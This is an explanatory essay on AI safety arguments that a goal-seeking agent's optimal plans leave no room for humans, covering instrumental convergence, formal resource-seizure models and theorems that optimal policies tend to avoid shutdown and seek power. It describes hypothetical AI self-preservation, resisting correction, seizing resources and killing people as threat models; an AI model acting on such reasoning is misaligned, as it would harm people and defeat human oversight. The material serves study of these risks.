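# Do the optimal policies of a goal-seeking agent leave room for humans, and should alignment be solved before capabilities?

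## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

The field of AI safety studies how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Two linked claims have been part of the field from early on. The first is that, for most goals an AI system might have, the best plan for reaching the goal includes no people and leaves them no resources. The second is that developers must therefore learn to give AI systems the right goals before they build systems capable enough to carry out such plans.

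People who accept the claim about plans usually accept the claim about order too, but it is possible to accept either one without the other. Someone might agree that the best plans leave no room for humans and still think that researchers need a fairly powerful system to study before they can learn to control a powerful one. Someone else might doubt that most goals are dangerous and still want the safety work done first, because even a one-in-ten chance of a deadly goal would be too high.

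### The basic terms

An *agent* is anything that chooses actions to bring something about. A person driving to work is an agent, and so is a chess program that picks the moves most likely to win.

A *terminal goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps to reach a terminal goal. If a woman buys a train ticket to visit her sister, the visit is her terminal goal and the ticket is instrumental. She would have no use for the ticket if her sister came to her instead. *Instrumental convergence* is the claim that agents with very different terminal goals share many instrumental goals, such as survival and resources. For example, someone saving for a wedding and someone saving for a boat both want money, and both need to stay alive to use it.

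A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does in each situation. A commuter's policy might be to cycle when it is dry and take the bus when it rains. An *optimal policy* is one that scores at least as high on the agent's goal as any other available policy. If the commuter cares only about travel time, her optimal policy is whatever gets her to work soonest on average, even if that means running red lights and riding on crowded pavements. A policy can therefore be optimal without being good, because anything the goal leaves out counts for nothing. Which policy is optimal also depends on which policies are available. If a police officer is standing at the junction, the commuter's optimal policy may be to obey the law, even though her goal hasn't changed. Good behaviour from a weak agent is therefore poor evidence of what the same agent would do with more options.

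*Capabilities* are what an AI system is able to do, whatever it is trying to do. *Alignment* means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, or what is good for people. With a taxi driver, skill at the wheel is capability; whether he is heading for the passenger's hotel is a matter of alignment. (The "or" in that definition hides a real difficulty, because what a user intends may be bad for everyone else.)

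A *superintelligence* would be an AI system far better than the best humans at nearly all mental work. Chess engines already have that kind of lead over grandmasters in chess, and a superintelligence would also have it in science, business, persuasion and military planning.

The *orthogonality thesis* is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any terminal goal. A locksmith's skill, for example, is as useful to a burglar as to an owner who has lost their keys. If the thesis is true, intelligence alone does not guarantee that a machine will care about people. But the thesis is only about what is possible, so it gives no reason to expect that the machines developers actually build will have strange goals.

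### Three meanings of "no room for humans"

The phrase is loose, and a good deal of disagreement comes from writers who have different outcomes in mind.

The mildest reading, called *omission* here, is that the optimal plan gives people no role and sets nothing aside for them, much as the plan for a car park makes no provision for beetles. Omission leaves people's fate open, since they may still do well, as beetles at the edge of the site may.

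*Extinction* is a stronger reading, in which the optimal plan is incompatible with human survival, either because it uses up what people live on or because it removes them as a threat. *Disempowerment* means that people survive but permanently lose the ability to decide their own future, like animals in a well-run zoo.

Omission from an agent's plan need not lead to human extinction or disempowerment. Humans could also have a place in the plan without being free. For example, an agent whose goal was as many smiling human faces as possible would need people, but would not need them to be free. Arguments about one reading therefore do not settle the others. Whether a powerful agent would leave humans a small share of what it controls bears mainly on extinction. The theorems about optimal policies, which concern how many options an agent keeps open, bear more on disempowerment.

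### The argument, premise by premise

Different writers put the argument differently, but most versions need something like these steps.

1. A sufficiently capable AI system will pursue some goal and will find policies close to the optimal one. See *What tests and incidents with current systems show*.
2. Most of the terminal goals it might have place no value on people. See *Why a goal that says nothing about people rarely includes them* and *Whether trained systems have goals drawn at random*.
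3. People and the agent compete for resources, because the land, energy and matter that people depend on are useful for nearly any goal. See *Why a goal that says nothing about people rarely includes them*, which sets out a simple model of this, *What the theorems about optimal policies prove* and *Whether a powerful agent would leave humans a small share*.
4. In a conflict with humanity, such an agent could win. See *Whether seeking power amounts to removing humans from control*.
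5. Developers find it hard to give a system exactly the goal they intend. See *Whether trained systems have goals drawn at random* and *What tests and incidents with current systems show*.
6. Nobody can undo the failure afterwards. See *The argument for solving alignment first, and models of the timing*.
7. Therefore developers must solve alignment before capabilities reach that level. See *Whether alignment can be solved before the capabilities exist* and *What developers and governments have done about the order*.

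The word "most" in the second premise has no meaning until someone chooses how to weight the possible goals, because there are infinitely many of them. A weighting that treats every describable goal alike may have little in common with the goals that training tends to produce. Philosophers use the term *counting argument* for reasoning that an outcome is likely because most of the possible goals lead to it.

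Beyond the six premises, the conclusion also assumes that researchers can solve alignment in advance and that someone can hold capabilities back while they do. A weaker version requires only *differential development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first.

Doubt about any single step weakens the argument but does not refute it. If a reader gives each of the six premises an 80 per cent chance of being true, granted the ones before it, the chance that all six are true is about 26 per cent. That is well short of "probably", but still a very high risk for an outcome as serious as the end of human control.

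### Where the argument came from

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro published an early version of the argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). His opening example is a chess-playing robot. Unless its designers take precautions, he argued, the robot will resist attempts to switch it off, copy itself onto other machines and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this helps it to play more and better chess. His list of drives also includes self-improvement and protecting the system's own goal from change. Omohundro used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless something specifically counteracts it, so designers may be able to remove it.

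The philosopher Nick Bostrom combined the orthogonality thesis with instrumental convergence in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Neither idea is very alarming alone. Shared instrumental goals would do little harm if intelligence came with good goals, and a machine with an odd goal might just be useless if odd goals led to no shared instrumental goals. Together, the two ideas suggest that a very wide range of goals, including trivial ones, would lead a capable agent to want the same things that people need. Bostrom claimed only that many agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because those goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of terminal goals and situations.

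Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, turned this material into a short public case in MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015). He claimed that humans have a general ability to solve problems, that AI systems could become much more intelligent than humans, that the decisions of such systems would then shape the future, and that these systems will not be beneficial by default. He also responded to opposing views on each claim.

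One view holds that there is no general intelligence and that the mind is a bundle of special-purpose modules. The economist Robin Hanson has defended versions of this view. On this view, computers will keep improving at tasks like chess or driving but will never become generally intelligent. Soares replied that people readily master fields that were utterly foreign to their ancestors.

He considered three objections to the idea that machines could far surpass people. The first is that brains do something no computer can copy. He answered that brains are physical systems, and that only problem-solving ability matters here, whatever one thinks about consciousness. The second is that the algorithms of intelligence are too complex for humans to program for many centuries. But the genus *Homo* diverged from its relatives only 2.8 million years ago, which gave evolution little time to build anything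 extremely complicated on top of what chimpanzees already had. The third is that humans are already near the physical limit of intelligence. He thought this as unlikely as a law of physics that stops aeroplanes from outflying birds, since physics seems to permit a simulated brain running at thousands of times normal speed.

MIRI rated the claim about shaping the future least certain. Its critics say that the world is too competitive for any machine to beat humanity as a whole, so AI systems would have to work and trade like everyone else. Soares partly agreed, saying that an AI system built to collect stamps would probably start by earning money and buying stamps. But a selfish agent trades only while trade gets it more than ignoring the economy and taking what it wants, and a large enough technological lead makes taking the better option. In his extreme case, the system develops nanomachines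 that turn all the matter they can reach into stamps, including people.

The objection to his last claim is that people have grown more peaceful as they have grown smarter, and that a smarter AI would understand human values better. Soares accepted that it would understand them, but understanding a value is different from acting on it. A system programmed to select plans that lead to a cancer-free future will judge any change to its own goal by whether the change helps to cure cancer. The most direct plan it finds might involve kidnapping people for experiments and resisting anyone who tried to alter the system.

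This reply is partly outdated because it assumes that computers do exactly what their programmers tell them. Developers of today's leading AI systems train them on human text and feedback rather than writing a goal into the program, and then have to find out what goals, if any, the systems have acquired. That could make matters worse, since nobody chose the goal, or better, since the training material is full of human concerns. The essay's claims are also more modest than the ones people now build on it. "Not beneficial by default" is a much weaker claim than "no room for humans", and Soares asked for safety research to start at once but did not ask for capabilities research to wait for it.

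### How common the argument is in public debate

*Why They Disagree* (Truong, Puranam and Koçak, 2025) analyses what guests said about AI on the Lex Fridman podcast, a long-form interview show that has hosted many of the best-known people in the debate. Truong, Puranam and Koçak study organisations and do not judge who is right. They treat each opinion as a chain of premises leading to a conclusion. Language models summarise the transcripts, extract the chains and sort the premises into five types: factual, forecast, causal, definitional and evaluative. The models also add premises that a speaker left unstated but needs for the chain to hold. Two models work independently, and a third compares their output and decides the final version. Two human coders checked the results. In the second round, neither found invented content, and one found a single missing conclusion.

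The September 2026 revision of the study covers episodes 1 to 493 and contains 1,943 conclusions about AI's risks and effects. Of these, 209 concern existential risk, with 106 pessimistic, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. The models then grouped the chains by causal story. The largest group on existential risk has 14 chains from 12 speakers. Their shared story is that AI systems become vastly more capable while pursuing goals at odds with human welfare, that they develop subgoals such as self-preservation and resource acquisition, that "the majority of possible goal structures have no place for humans", and that a capable misaligned system therefore displaces humanity.

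Still, 14 out of 106 is only about one in eight. Most of the pessimists on the show make other arguments, such as that AI will concentrate power in a few hands, which appears in seven chains. The models also wrote the sentence about goal structures to summarize several people's reasoning, so some of the 12 speakers may never have said anything about a majority of goals. And podcast guests are an unusual group, though an influential one.

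The optimists' replies correspond fairly closely to the premises. Five speakers argue that the urge to dominate comes from natural selection, not intelligence, so machines that never evolved will lack it. This is a good answer to the claim that AI will be aggressive by nature, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence, the argument that an AI without any such urge would still seek survival and resources if they helped it achieve its goal. Four speakers deny something closer to the orthogonality thesis. They say a mind intelligent enough to destroy the world would also be able to reason about ethics and would not pursue a single goal.

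Truong and colleagues also paired optimistic with pessimistic conclusions and looked for the premises on which each pair first disagreed. In the average pair, 40 per cent of these root disagreements were about causes, 26 per cent were about forecasts, and 11 per cent were about values. In one pair, AI researcher Yann LeCun expects safeguards to improve step by step, as they did for jet engines, while computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks permanent control of a superintelligence is impossible. Both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether capability will arrive gradually enough for safeguards to keep pace and whether anyone would get a second chance after a failure.

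## Why a goal that says nothing about people rarely includes them

A farmer who cares only about her wheat harvest has a reason to keep a hedge that shelters the crop from the wind. If she can buy a wire windbreak that does the same job on less land, her best plan is to pull up the hedge and sow wheat in the space it frees. She doesn't dislike the hedge, but her goal gives it no value of its own, so she keeps it only while she has no better use for the ground.

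In the informal argument about AI, people are in the position of the hedge. If an agent's goal gives no weight to people, they stay in its optimal plan only while they are the best available use of the matter, energy and land they take up. Someone who helps the agent's goal a little is still left out of the plan if the agent could turn the same food, land and electricity into something that helps more.

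The fifth chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, opens with a parable about aliens who care how many stones there are in a nest. Humans don't object to a prime number of stones in the house, but no human builder makes sure of it. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence with strange purposes would be just as unlikely to make sure that people flourish. In *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they argue that an AI would find people worth keeping only if they were the best way to satisfy some preference it has, and that for almost any preference they are not.

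The test doesn't depend on the AI having a single simple goal. In *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, another page of the supplement, Soares imagines how humanity would look to a being that cared only about titanium cubes. However many galaxies humans had, they would fill each one with people living varied and interesting lives, and would never decide they had enough and use the next one for cubes. Humans have thousands of different desires and would still leave no galaxies for cubes. An AI with equally complicated desires could likewise leave people out.

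AI systems can kill people without being hostile to them. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people at all and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

### Workers, trading partners and sources of information

People could pass the test if the agent needed their work. Today's AI systems depend on power stations that people maintain and chips that people make, so an AI that killed everyone now would soon stop running. Proponents of the argument expect this protection to last only until machines can do the same work for less. A commenter on *Four futures for cognitive labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicted that AIs will do all mental work using fewer resources than a human needs to survive.

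The economic principle of *comparative advantage* gives a reason to doubt that being worse at everything makes someone useless. Two parties gain if each does the work at which its lead is greatest or its lag smallest. A surgeon who types faster than her secretary still gains by employing him, because she can't operate during the hours she spends typing. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* applies this principle to AI. People's time and AI's computing power are both limited, so there should be tasks on which it makes no sense to spend computing power while a person is free to do them.

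The principle of comparative advantage guarantees that some trade would benefit both sides, but it doesn't guarantee a wage anyone can live on. Suppose a person needs ten units of energy a day for food and shelter, and a machine can do the same day's work for two. An employer who cares only about energy will pay the person at most two. Someone with another source of food might accept that wage, but anyone who depended on it would starve. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares this with what happened to horses. People still keep some for pleasure, but far fewer than before the car, and no economic law guaranteed horses a minimum number of jobs.

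The economist Noah Smith, who has used comparative advantage to argue that people will keep their jobs, accepts that the argument can fail if people and AIs compete for the same scarce resource. *I Don't See How Comparative Advantage Applies*, a critique of his case, develops this objection using energy as the example. This seems to be the weak point in the economic reply. Computing power is scarce partly because electricity and land are scarce, and people use both. An agent that could turn farmland into data centres would not have to accept the shortage of computing power.

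Trade also depends on neither side being able to take what the other has. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares writes that humans have not replaced cows largely because nobody can yet rearrange the material in a cow into something more useful, and that the number of cows may collapse when laboratories can grow meat. By the same reasoning, a capable enough AI would stop trading with people once it could turn their atoms into a better trading partner.

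Finally, an agent might keep people for what it could learn from them. Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?* that records of people might be enough. In the most plausible story they know of in which humanity lives on, the AI keeps records of the people who once lived and sells a copy to aliens it meets in deep space, who then run digital humans for their own purposes. They do not consider this a happy ending. A reader of *An appeal to AI superintelligence*, an open letter that asks a future AI to spare humanity, pointed out that conserving the three-toed sloth takes only a few thousand animals rather than a billion.

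*Epistle to the successor*, another letter to a future AI, argues for keeping people. An agent that expects to learn far more than it knows now should avoid destroying things it may later want, and restoring a lost ecosystem might take more resources than leaving it alone. This reason is harder to dismiss than the other two because it requires only that the agent be unsure what it will need, not that people be good at anything. But it supports keeping only a sample of people, perhaps a small one, and they need not be free.

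### Why the agent would not just go elsewhere

Soares thinks a powerful agent could have reason to use the Earth's living matter even though the universe contains vastly more matter and energy than the Earth. The agent can take both the sun and the living matter, so the relevant comparison is between the energy in the living matter and the energy needed to get it. And if the agent began with the sun, for example by surrounding it with energy collectors, the Earth would freeze.

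According to *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016), the average square metre of land receives around 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds around 100 million joules in plants and other living matter. The living matter therefore holds about as much energy as ten days of sunlight, and a year of sunlight on the same ground delivers more than 36 times as much. An agent with long-term plans would have more reason to want the ground than to want what grows on it, and people who live off that ground would fare no better than the plants.

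Soares adds that a superintelligence might also kill people to prevent competition, since humans who had built one superintelligence could build another that might seriously rival the first. He thinks killing people would be easier than watching them forever.

This all applies to an agent completely indifferent to people. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied under the post that people's resources are such a tiny share of what the agent could have that even very slight concern for people might be enough to save them. The section *Whether a powerful agent would leave humans a small share* covers this objection.

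### Does "not the best use" mean "no room"?

The philosopher David Chalmers asked for a standard version of the case for AI catastrophe, with premises and a conclusion. MIRI's Rob Bensinger responded with *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin* (2023). The argument concerns AI systems that can reason about all the hard sciences roughly as well as people can. A simplified version follows.

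1. Without breakthroughs in alignment, such systems will want to kill all humans if they can, provided that they understand their situation and do not value human survival for its own sake.
2. Without such breakthroughs, they will not value human survival for its own sake.
3. Without such breakthroughs or worldwide coordination, developers will soon make these systems capable of killing everyone.
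4. If breakthroughs and coordination are both very unlikely to come in time, the first three premises make it very likely that early systems of this kind will kill everyone.
5. Both are very unlikely to come in time.

Bensinger says people who expect catastrophe do so for many separate reasons, not because of a tidy deduction. He arranged some of those reasons as premises to make them easier to discuss.

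The resource argument supports the first premise. Bensinger says the premise needs *catastrophic* instrumental convergence, meaning that a wide variety of goals favour killing everyone when the chance comes. Ordinary instrumental convergence is not enough, because an agent might want resources and still have no reason to harm anyone. He thinks most goals that give people no value would favour any "sufficiently cheap and reliable" way to kill them all, because humans are possible threats and both use resources and consist of them. An agent without such a method might live peacefully beside people for a long time.

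In a September 2025 LessWrong post, *Is there not legitimate disagreement about this premise of IABI,ED?*, the user enfascination criticized how Yudkowsky and Soares's book handles this step. Yudkowsky and Soares write that flourishing people are not the most efficient way to fulfil strange alien purposes, and that they could end the chapter there, but that many people find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow. Enfascination argued that this treats disagreement as an emotional problem, and that an honest book would have presented the conflict between an indifferent AI and human wellbeing as an assumption. Another user, Cole Wyeth, saw nothing wrong with warning readers about a possible bias, especially since the book goes on to give more detailed arguments. He asked which strong counterargument Yudkowsky and Soares had missed, and enfascination left that for another thread.

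A third user, Archimedes, got closer to the real issue. If the purposes are strange enough, he wrote, it is almost true by definition that human flourishing is not the most efficient way to fulfil them. It is less clear whether some of those purposes could be compatible with human flourishing anyway. On his reading, Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim that the two are incompatible, only that flourishing is a small target that developers are very unlikely to hit with their present methods. (A later reply in the same thread objected to the word "alien", since sceptics doubt that an AI trained on human writing would have alien purposes at all.)

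Archimedes is right that the inference from "not the best use" to "no room" has a gap. Suppose a field could earn a landowner £1,000 as a vineyard or £990 as a campsite. If she cares only about money and always picks the best option, she will give the campsite no land. The campsite may survive if she stops looking once she has a decent income, if she has all the money she could ever use, or if vines and tents can share the field. The inference therefore holds only for a strict maximiser that can always use more resources and cannot put the same ones to both uses.

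### A model with regions and resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares stated the informal argument mathematically, so that readers can check which assumptions it needs. In their model, the universe consists of separate regions. At each time step, the agent picks an action for each region, and that action and the region's current state determine its next state.

The agent also has a pool of resources, which includes matter, energy, machines and technical knowledge. At each step it divides these resources among the regions, and what it sends to a region determines what it can do there. For example, it needs fuel to run a digger. An action can use up resources, return them to the pool or add new ones to it. The agent can always do nothing in a region, which uses no resources.

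A *utility function*, which is a rule that gives each outcome a number, represents the agent's goal. In this model each region has its own score, and the agent's total is the sum of the scores:

U = U₁ + U₂ + … + Uₙ

The agent scores each region of the universe only by its final state, and picks the sequence of actions that produces the highest total. It is *indifferent* to a region if the region's score stays the same whatever happens there. Let h be the region where humans live. If the agent is indifferent to h, its only reason to act there is to get resources for use elsewhere.

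Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a series of actions in a region a *cheap lunch* if every step returns at least the resources that went into it and at least one step returns more. Their example is solar panels, which take energy to make but later repay it. The example fits the definition only loosely, because making the panels and collecting the energy would have to count as one step. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans elsewhere if it borrows only resources that those plans leave idle.

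Their first theorem is weak. If an indifferent agent has an optimal plan and there is a compatible cheap lunch in h, then at least one optimal plan draws resources from h. The proof adds the cheap lunch to an optimal plan that leaves h alone. Nothing elsewhere changes, because the lunch returns everything it borrows, and the score of h doesn't change either, so the new plan is as good as the old one. The agent might pick either plan, so the theorem shows only that people can't count on it to leave them alone.

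The second theorem gives a condition under which every optimal plan takes resources from h. Let u be the best score the agent can get from all the other regions without taking anything from h. The condition is that a compatible cheap lunch in h would supply the resources for a plan in the other regions that scores more than u.

The agent is indifferent to what happens in h, so h always adds the same constant k to its total. If the agent takes the resources from h and uses them to carry out the better plan, its total is v + k. Any plan that takes nothing from h scores at most u + k, which is less, so it cannot be optimal.

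A third theorem covers an agent that cares somewhat about h. Let d be the difference between h's best and worst possible scores. If v is greater than u + d, every optimal plan still draws resources from h. Concern for the human region is therefore sure to keep the agent away only if it outweighs what the agent could gain elsewhere.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares admit that the mathematics is not difficult and that the theorems will look trivial to anyone who already accepts the informal argument. The theorems also don't show that the agent would leave people worse off, because "drawing resources from h" includes buying them. An agent that paid a fair price for one barrel of oil would satisfy all three theorems, and the people who sold it could be better off.

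The claim that the agent takes everything comes from an example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells, and each cell holds a 0, a 1 or an X (burnt out). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, or spend a unit to change a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible in certain regions. If the goal doesn't cover a region h, and the other regions start with at least as many 0s as h has cells, then every optimal plan burns all the cells in h or all but one. If two cells were left unburnt, the agent could always have used them to add another 1 somewhere else.

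If the agent cares about h, it turns cells there into 1s and burns the rest, leaving at most one 0. This may be no better for the people who live there, because they have their own preferences about the pattern. The agent's reason to burn cells in h also depends on the number of 0s in the other regions. If those regions had only three 0s, the agent would need just three units of energy and would have no reason either to burn the remaining cells in h or to spare them.

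### When the agent trades and when it takes

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote partly in reply to people who expected advanced AI to be peaceful. Frank Tipler had argued that powerful agents would leave humanity alone because resources are so plentiful. Mark Waser had argued that intelligent systems must become ethical because cooperation and trade help with nearly any goal. In the model, Waser's argument holds only while trade is the easiest way to get resources from people. Soares made a similar point about his stamp collector.

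In a small example, an agent wants to print as many stamps as possible, and each stamp takes one unit of energy. The first of three regions is its printing works, where it has 30 units in store. The second is an empty desert with 100 units. Extracting them takes 20 units, for a net gain of 80. The third is an inhabited valley with 60 units. The people there will sell 25 units in return for goods that take the agent 10 units to make, so the net gain from trade is 15. The agent could instead seize all 60 units. Seizure uses 10 units if the people can barely resist, for a net gain of 50, and 50 units if they can fight back well, for a net gain of 10.

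| What the agent does in the valley | Stamps if seizure costs 10 | Stamps if seizure costs 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves it alone | 110 | 110 |
| Trades | 125 | 125 |
| Seizes the energy | 160 | 120 |

The agent seizes the valley in the first case and trades in the second. It switches when seizure uses up 45 units, because 60 − 45 equals the 15 units it could get from trade. The desert has more energy than the valley but doesn't affect the choice, since it adds the same 80 stamps to every row. This is why Soares is unconvinced by the argument that there is plenty of energy elsewhere.

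The agent's goal and the people in the valley are the same in both columns. The columns differ only in how many resources the agent would use up in a seizure, and better technology on its side could reduce that amount. Bostrom calls a lead so large that nobody can stop the agent a *decisive strategic advantage*, and Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect trade to end at that point, if not before.

The answer can also depend on how far ahead the agent looks. If the people could sell the same amount every year, four years of trade would bring in 60 units, more than the 50 from a single easy seizure. A patient agent would then keep trading, unless it had a better use for the land. If solar panels in the valley brought in 20 units a year, seizure would again bring in more than trade, by a margin that grew every year. The solar panels correspond to the better trading partner in Soares's argument about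 cows.

The agent might also care a little about the valley. If it valued an unspoilt valley as much as 36 stamps, it would trade even when seizing the valley took few resources, because seizure would gain it only 35 more stamps than trade.

### What the model assumes

The agent in the model always finds the best plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that no real system could do this, and that their model can't show when a more limited system would start to behave dangerously. They think a system that came close to maximising would probably strip a region too, if it could work out how. A system doesn't have to maximise, though. The economist Herbert Simon described agents that *satisfice*, meaning they accept any plan that is good enough. Satisficing can leave room for people but doesn't guarantee it. A satisficer that wanted at least 100 stamps could leave the valley alone and have 110,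 or seize it and have 160.

The stronger theorem also requires that more resources keep helping the agent achieve its goal. If the goal were to print exactly 100 stamps, the valley would add nothing, and only the first, weaker theorem would apply. A real agent might still want extra energy to check and guard the stamps if it doubted that the count was right or that the stamps were safe, but the agent in the model has no such doubts.

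In the model, resistance can only use up the agent's resources, and the model's assumptions keep that loss small. What happens in one region depends only on its own state and on what the agent does there. The people in the valley can destroy whatever the agent sends against them, but they can't sabotage the printing works or form an alliance with people in another region. They also can't switch the agent off, because it is not a physical part of its universe. Real people could try all of these things. For a system only slightly stronger than its opponents, such retaliation could easily make seizure not worthwhile.

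Finally, the agent in the model knows exactly what each action will do, so it has nothing to learn from people and no reason to keep them in case they turn out to be useful. The argument from *Epistle to the successor* therefore can't arise in the model, and the theorems are no evidence against it.

The theorems show that an AI's indifference to people would not by itself lead it to leave them alone. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say this doesn't make every powerful AI dangerous. Developers could avoid building maximisers, or could give a maximiser a goal that includes the right concern for the places where people live. The theorems also assume an agent that is indifferent to people or nearly so, and they don't show what share of possible goals would produce such an agent.

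## What the theorems about optimal policies prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares assumed an agent indifferent to people and a world of regions and resources. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) made neither assumption. They counted goals to find out whether most of them make it optimal for an agent to stay switched on and keep its options open. They traced this tendency to the structure of the environment, whereas some AI researchers had attributed the worry about it to a habit of treating machines like people. An agent that stays on can usually reach more outcomes than one that is off, so more goals favour staying on.

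### States, rewards and options

The theorems apply to *Markov decision processes* (MDPs), which are mathematical models of an agent moving between states. In each state the agent chooses an action, and the state and action together determine the probability of moving to each possible next state. How the agent reached its current state doesn't affect these probabilities. A *reward function* gives each state a number, and the agent receives that number as reward at every time step it spends in the state.

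The *discount rate*, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight the agent gives later rewards. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later, 0.81 after two steps and about 0.35 after ten. At γ = 0.5, the same reward counts as about 0.001 after ten steps.

A policy's *visit distribution* lists how much time the agent spends in each state, with later steps discounted in the same way. Suppose a robot starts in a hall, moves into the kitchen and stays there. At γ = 0.9, its visit distribution is 1 for the hall and 9 for the kitchen, because 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 9. If the reward is 0.2 in the hall and 0.5 in the kitchen, the policy scores 1 × 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7. The agent's options in a state are the visit distributions it can produce from there, and an optimal policy produces the one with the highest score.

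In the main example that Turner and colleagues use, the agent can go from its starting state to three places:

- a shutdown state, which it can never leave
- the left side, where it can stay in one state (L1) or go back and forth between L1 and a second state (L2), but can't stay in L2
- the right side, where it can stay in either of two states (R1 and R2) or move between them

Each side also has an entrance, which makes eight states in all.

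### How POWER is calculated

In everyday speech, people have power if they can achieve many different things. Turner and colleagues turn this into a number by asking how well an agent could do from a given state, on average, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [V(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here R is a reward function, R(s) is the reward it gives to state s, and V(s, γ) is the score of an optimal policy that starts in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent is already in s and gets that reward whatever it does. The factor (1 − γ)/γ converts the total, which would otherwise grow without limit as γ approaches 1, into an average per step.

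Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. An agent in the shutdown state gets that state's reward forever, and that reward is 1/2 on average. An agent in R1 can settle in whichever of R1 and R2 has the higher reward. The larger of two such numbers is 2/3 on average, so R1 has a POWER of 2/3.

L1 is in between. The agent stays there if L1 has the higher reward; otherwise it alternates between L1 and L2, collecting L2's reward only every other step. With rewards of 0.4 for L1 and 0.9 for L2, for example, alternating is worth about 0.66 per step at γ = 0.9. Averaged over all possible rewards, L1's POWER is (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ).

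| State | POWER at γ = 0.1 | POWER at γ = 0.5 | POWER at γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| L1 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| R1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

An impatient agent cares little about what happens after the next step, so L1 is nearly as good for it as R1. A patient agent loses more from having to leave L2 repeatedly.

### What "most goals" means

These figures depend on how the rewards are drawn. If only the shutdown state carries reward, for example, it has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore needed a definition of "most" that doesn't depend on any one way of drawing rewards.

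Their solution is to shuffle. Take any reward function and list every way of handing the same numbers out to different states. This list is the reward function's *orbit*. Each member of the orbit then votes on which of two states has more POWER, or on which of two actions is better, and members for which the two are equal abstain. A claim holds for "most" reward functions if its side gets at least as many votes as the other side in every orbit. (The full definition also covers probability distributions over reward functions, which it shuffles in the same way.)

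Suppose two of the eight states have a reward of 1 and the other six have 0. There are 28 ways to place the two rewards. R1 has more POWER than L1 in 11 of them, L1 has more in 9, and they are equal in 8. If only one state has a reward, R1 has more POWER in two of the eight possible placements, L1 has more in two, and they are equal in four.

"Most" can therefore mean a narrow majority or even a tie, which is weaker than its everyday meaning. The count also weights every member of an orbit equally. Turner and colleagues note that some members may be much more likely than others in practice, because designers try to specify good reward functions rather than assign rewards at random.

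### Why the side with more options can't lose the vote

The proofs work by swapping rewards between states. If a reward function makes going left better than going right, we can exchange the rewards of L1 and R1, of L2 and R2, and of the two entrances. The agent can then collect on the right whatever it could previously collect on the left, by making the matching moves. The left side now has the right side's old rewards, but the agent has fewer ways to collect them because it can't stay in L2. The swapped reward function therefore makes going right better.

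The swap turns different reward functions into different reward functions, so each one that favors the left is matched with a separate one that favors the right. At least as many reward functions therefore favor the right as favor the left.

Proposition 6.9 in the paper is the general version. Suppose an agent can choose between two actions, and some swap of states turns every option that follows the smaller action into an option that follows the larger one. Suppose also that the agent can't return to this choice after taking the smaller action, and that it can reach the states that follow each action only by taking that action at this choice. Then, at every discount rate, the larger action leads to more POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal for most reward functions. For an agent in a room with a vase, Turner and colleagues take the proposition to suggest that optimal policies tend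 not to break the vase immediately, since breaking it would only remove options.

Few environments contain such an exact copy, which limits the proposition. A small irregularity on one side, such as a door that sometimes sticks, can break the match.

### Where a patient agent ends up

Theorem 6.13 applies more widely, but only to an agent that doesn't discount the future (γ = 1) and so maximises its average reward over an endless future. That average depends only on the pattern the agent settles into, which Turner and colleagues describe by the share of time it spends in each state. In the eight-state example, the agent can settle in the shutdown state, L1, R1 or R2, or alternate between the two states on one side. Alternating between R1 and R2 is never the only best choice, because staying in the better of the two is at least as good.

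The theorem compares two sets of these long-run patterns. If some swap of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger one, then most reward functions favour ending up in the larger set. The theorem also requires that the two sets share no states with any other pattern that could be the single best. For example, if a robot can reach three similar rooms, more reward functions favour its ending up in one of the first two rooms than in the third.

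Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state in which the agent can stay for ever. For most reward functions, it is at least as likely to be optimal to end up somewhere else. The agent may still pass through the state, as a robot may cross the middle of a room even though few goals would have it stand there permanently. But the agent can't leave a shutdown state, so it can end up elsewhere only if it never enters. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of long-run patterns. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, including ones that have nothing to do with Pac-Man's usual score.

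The corollary guarantees only a majority, but the share can be much larger. Suppose the agent can reach one shutdown state and n other states in which it could stay. If the states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each of the n + 1 states is equally likely to have the highest reward, so shutdown is optimal with probability 1/(n + 1). That probability is one in ten if n is 9 and one in a thousand if n is 999.

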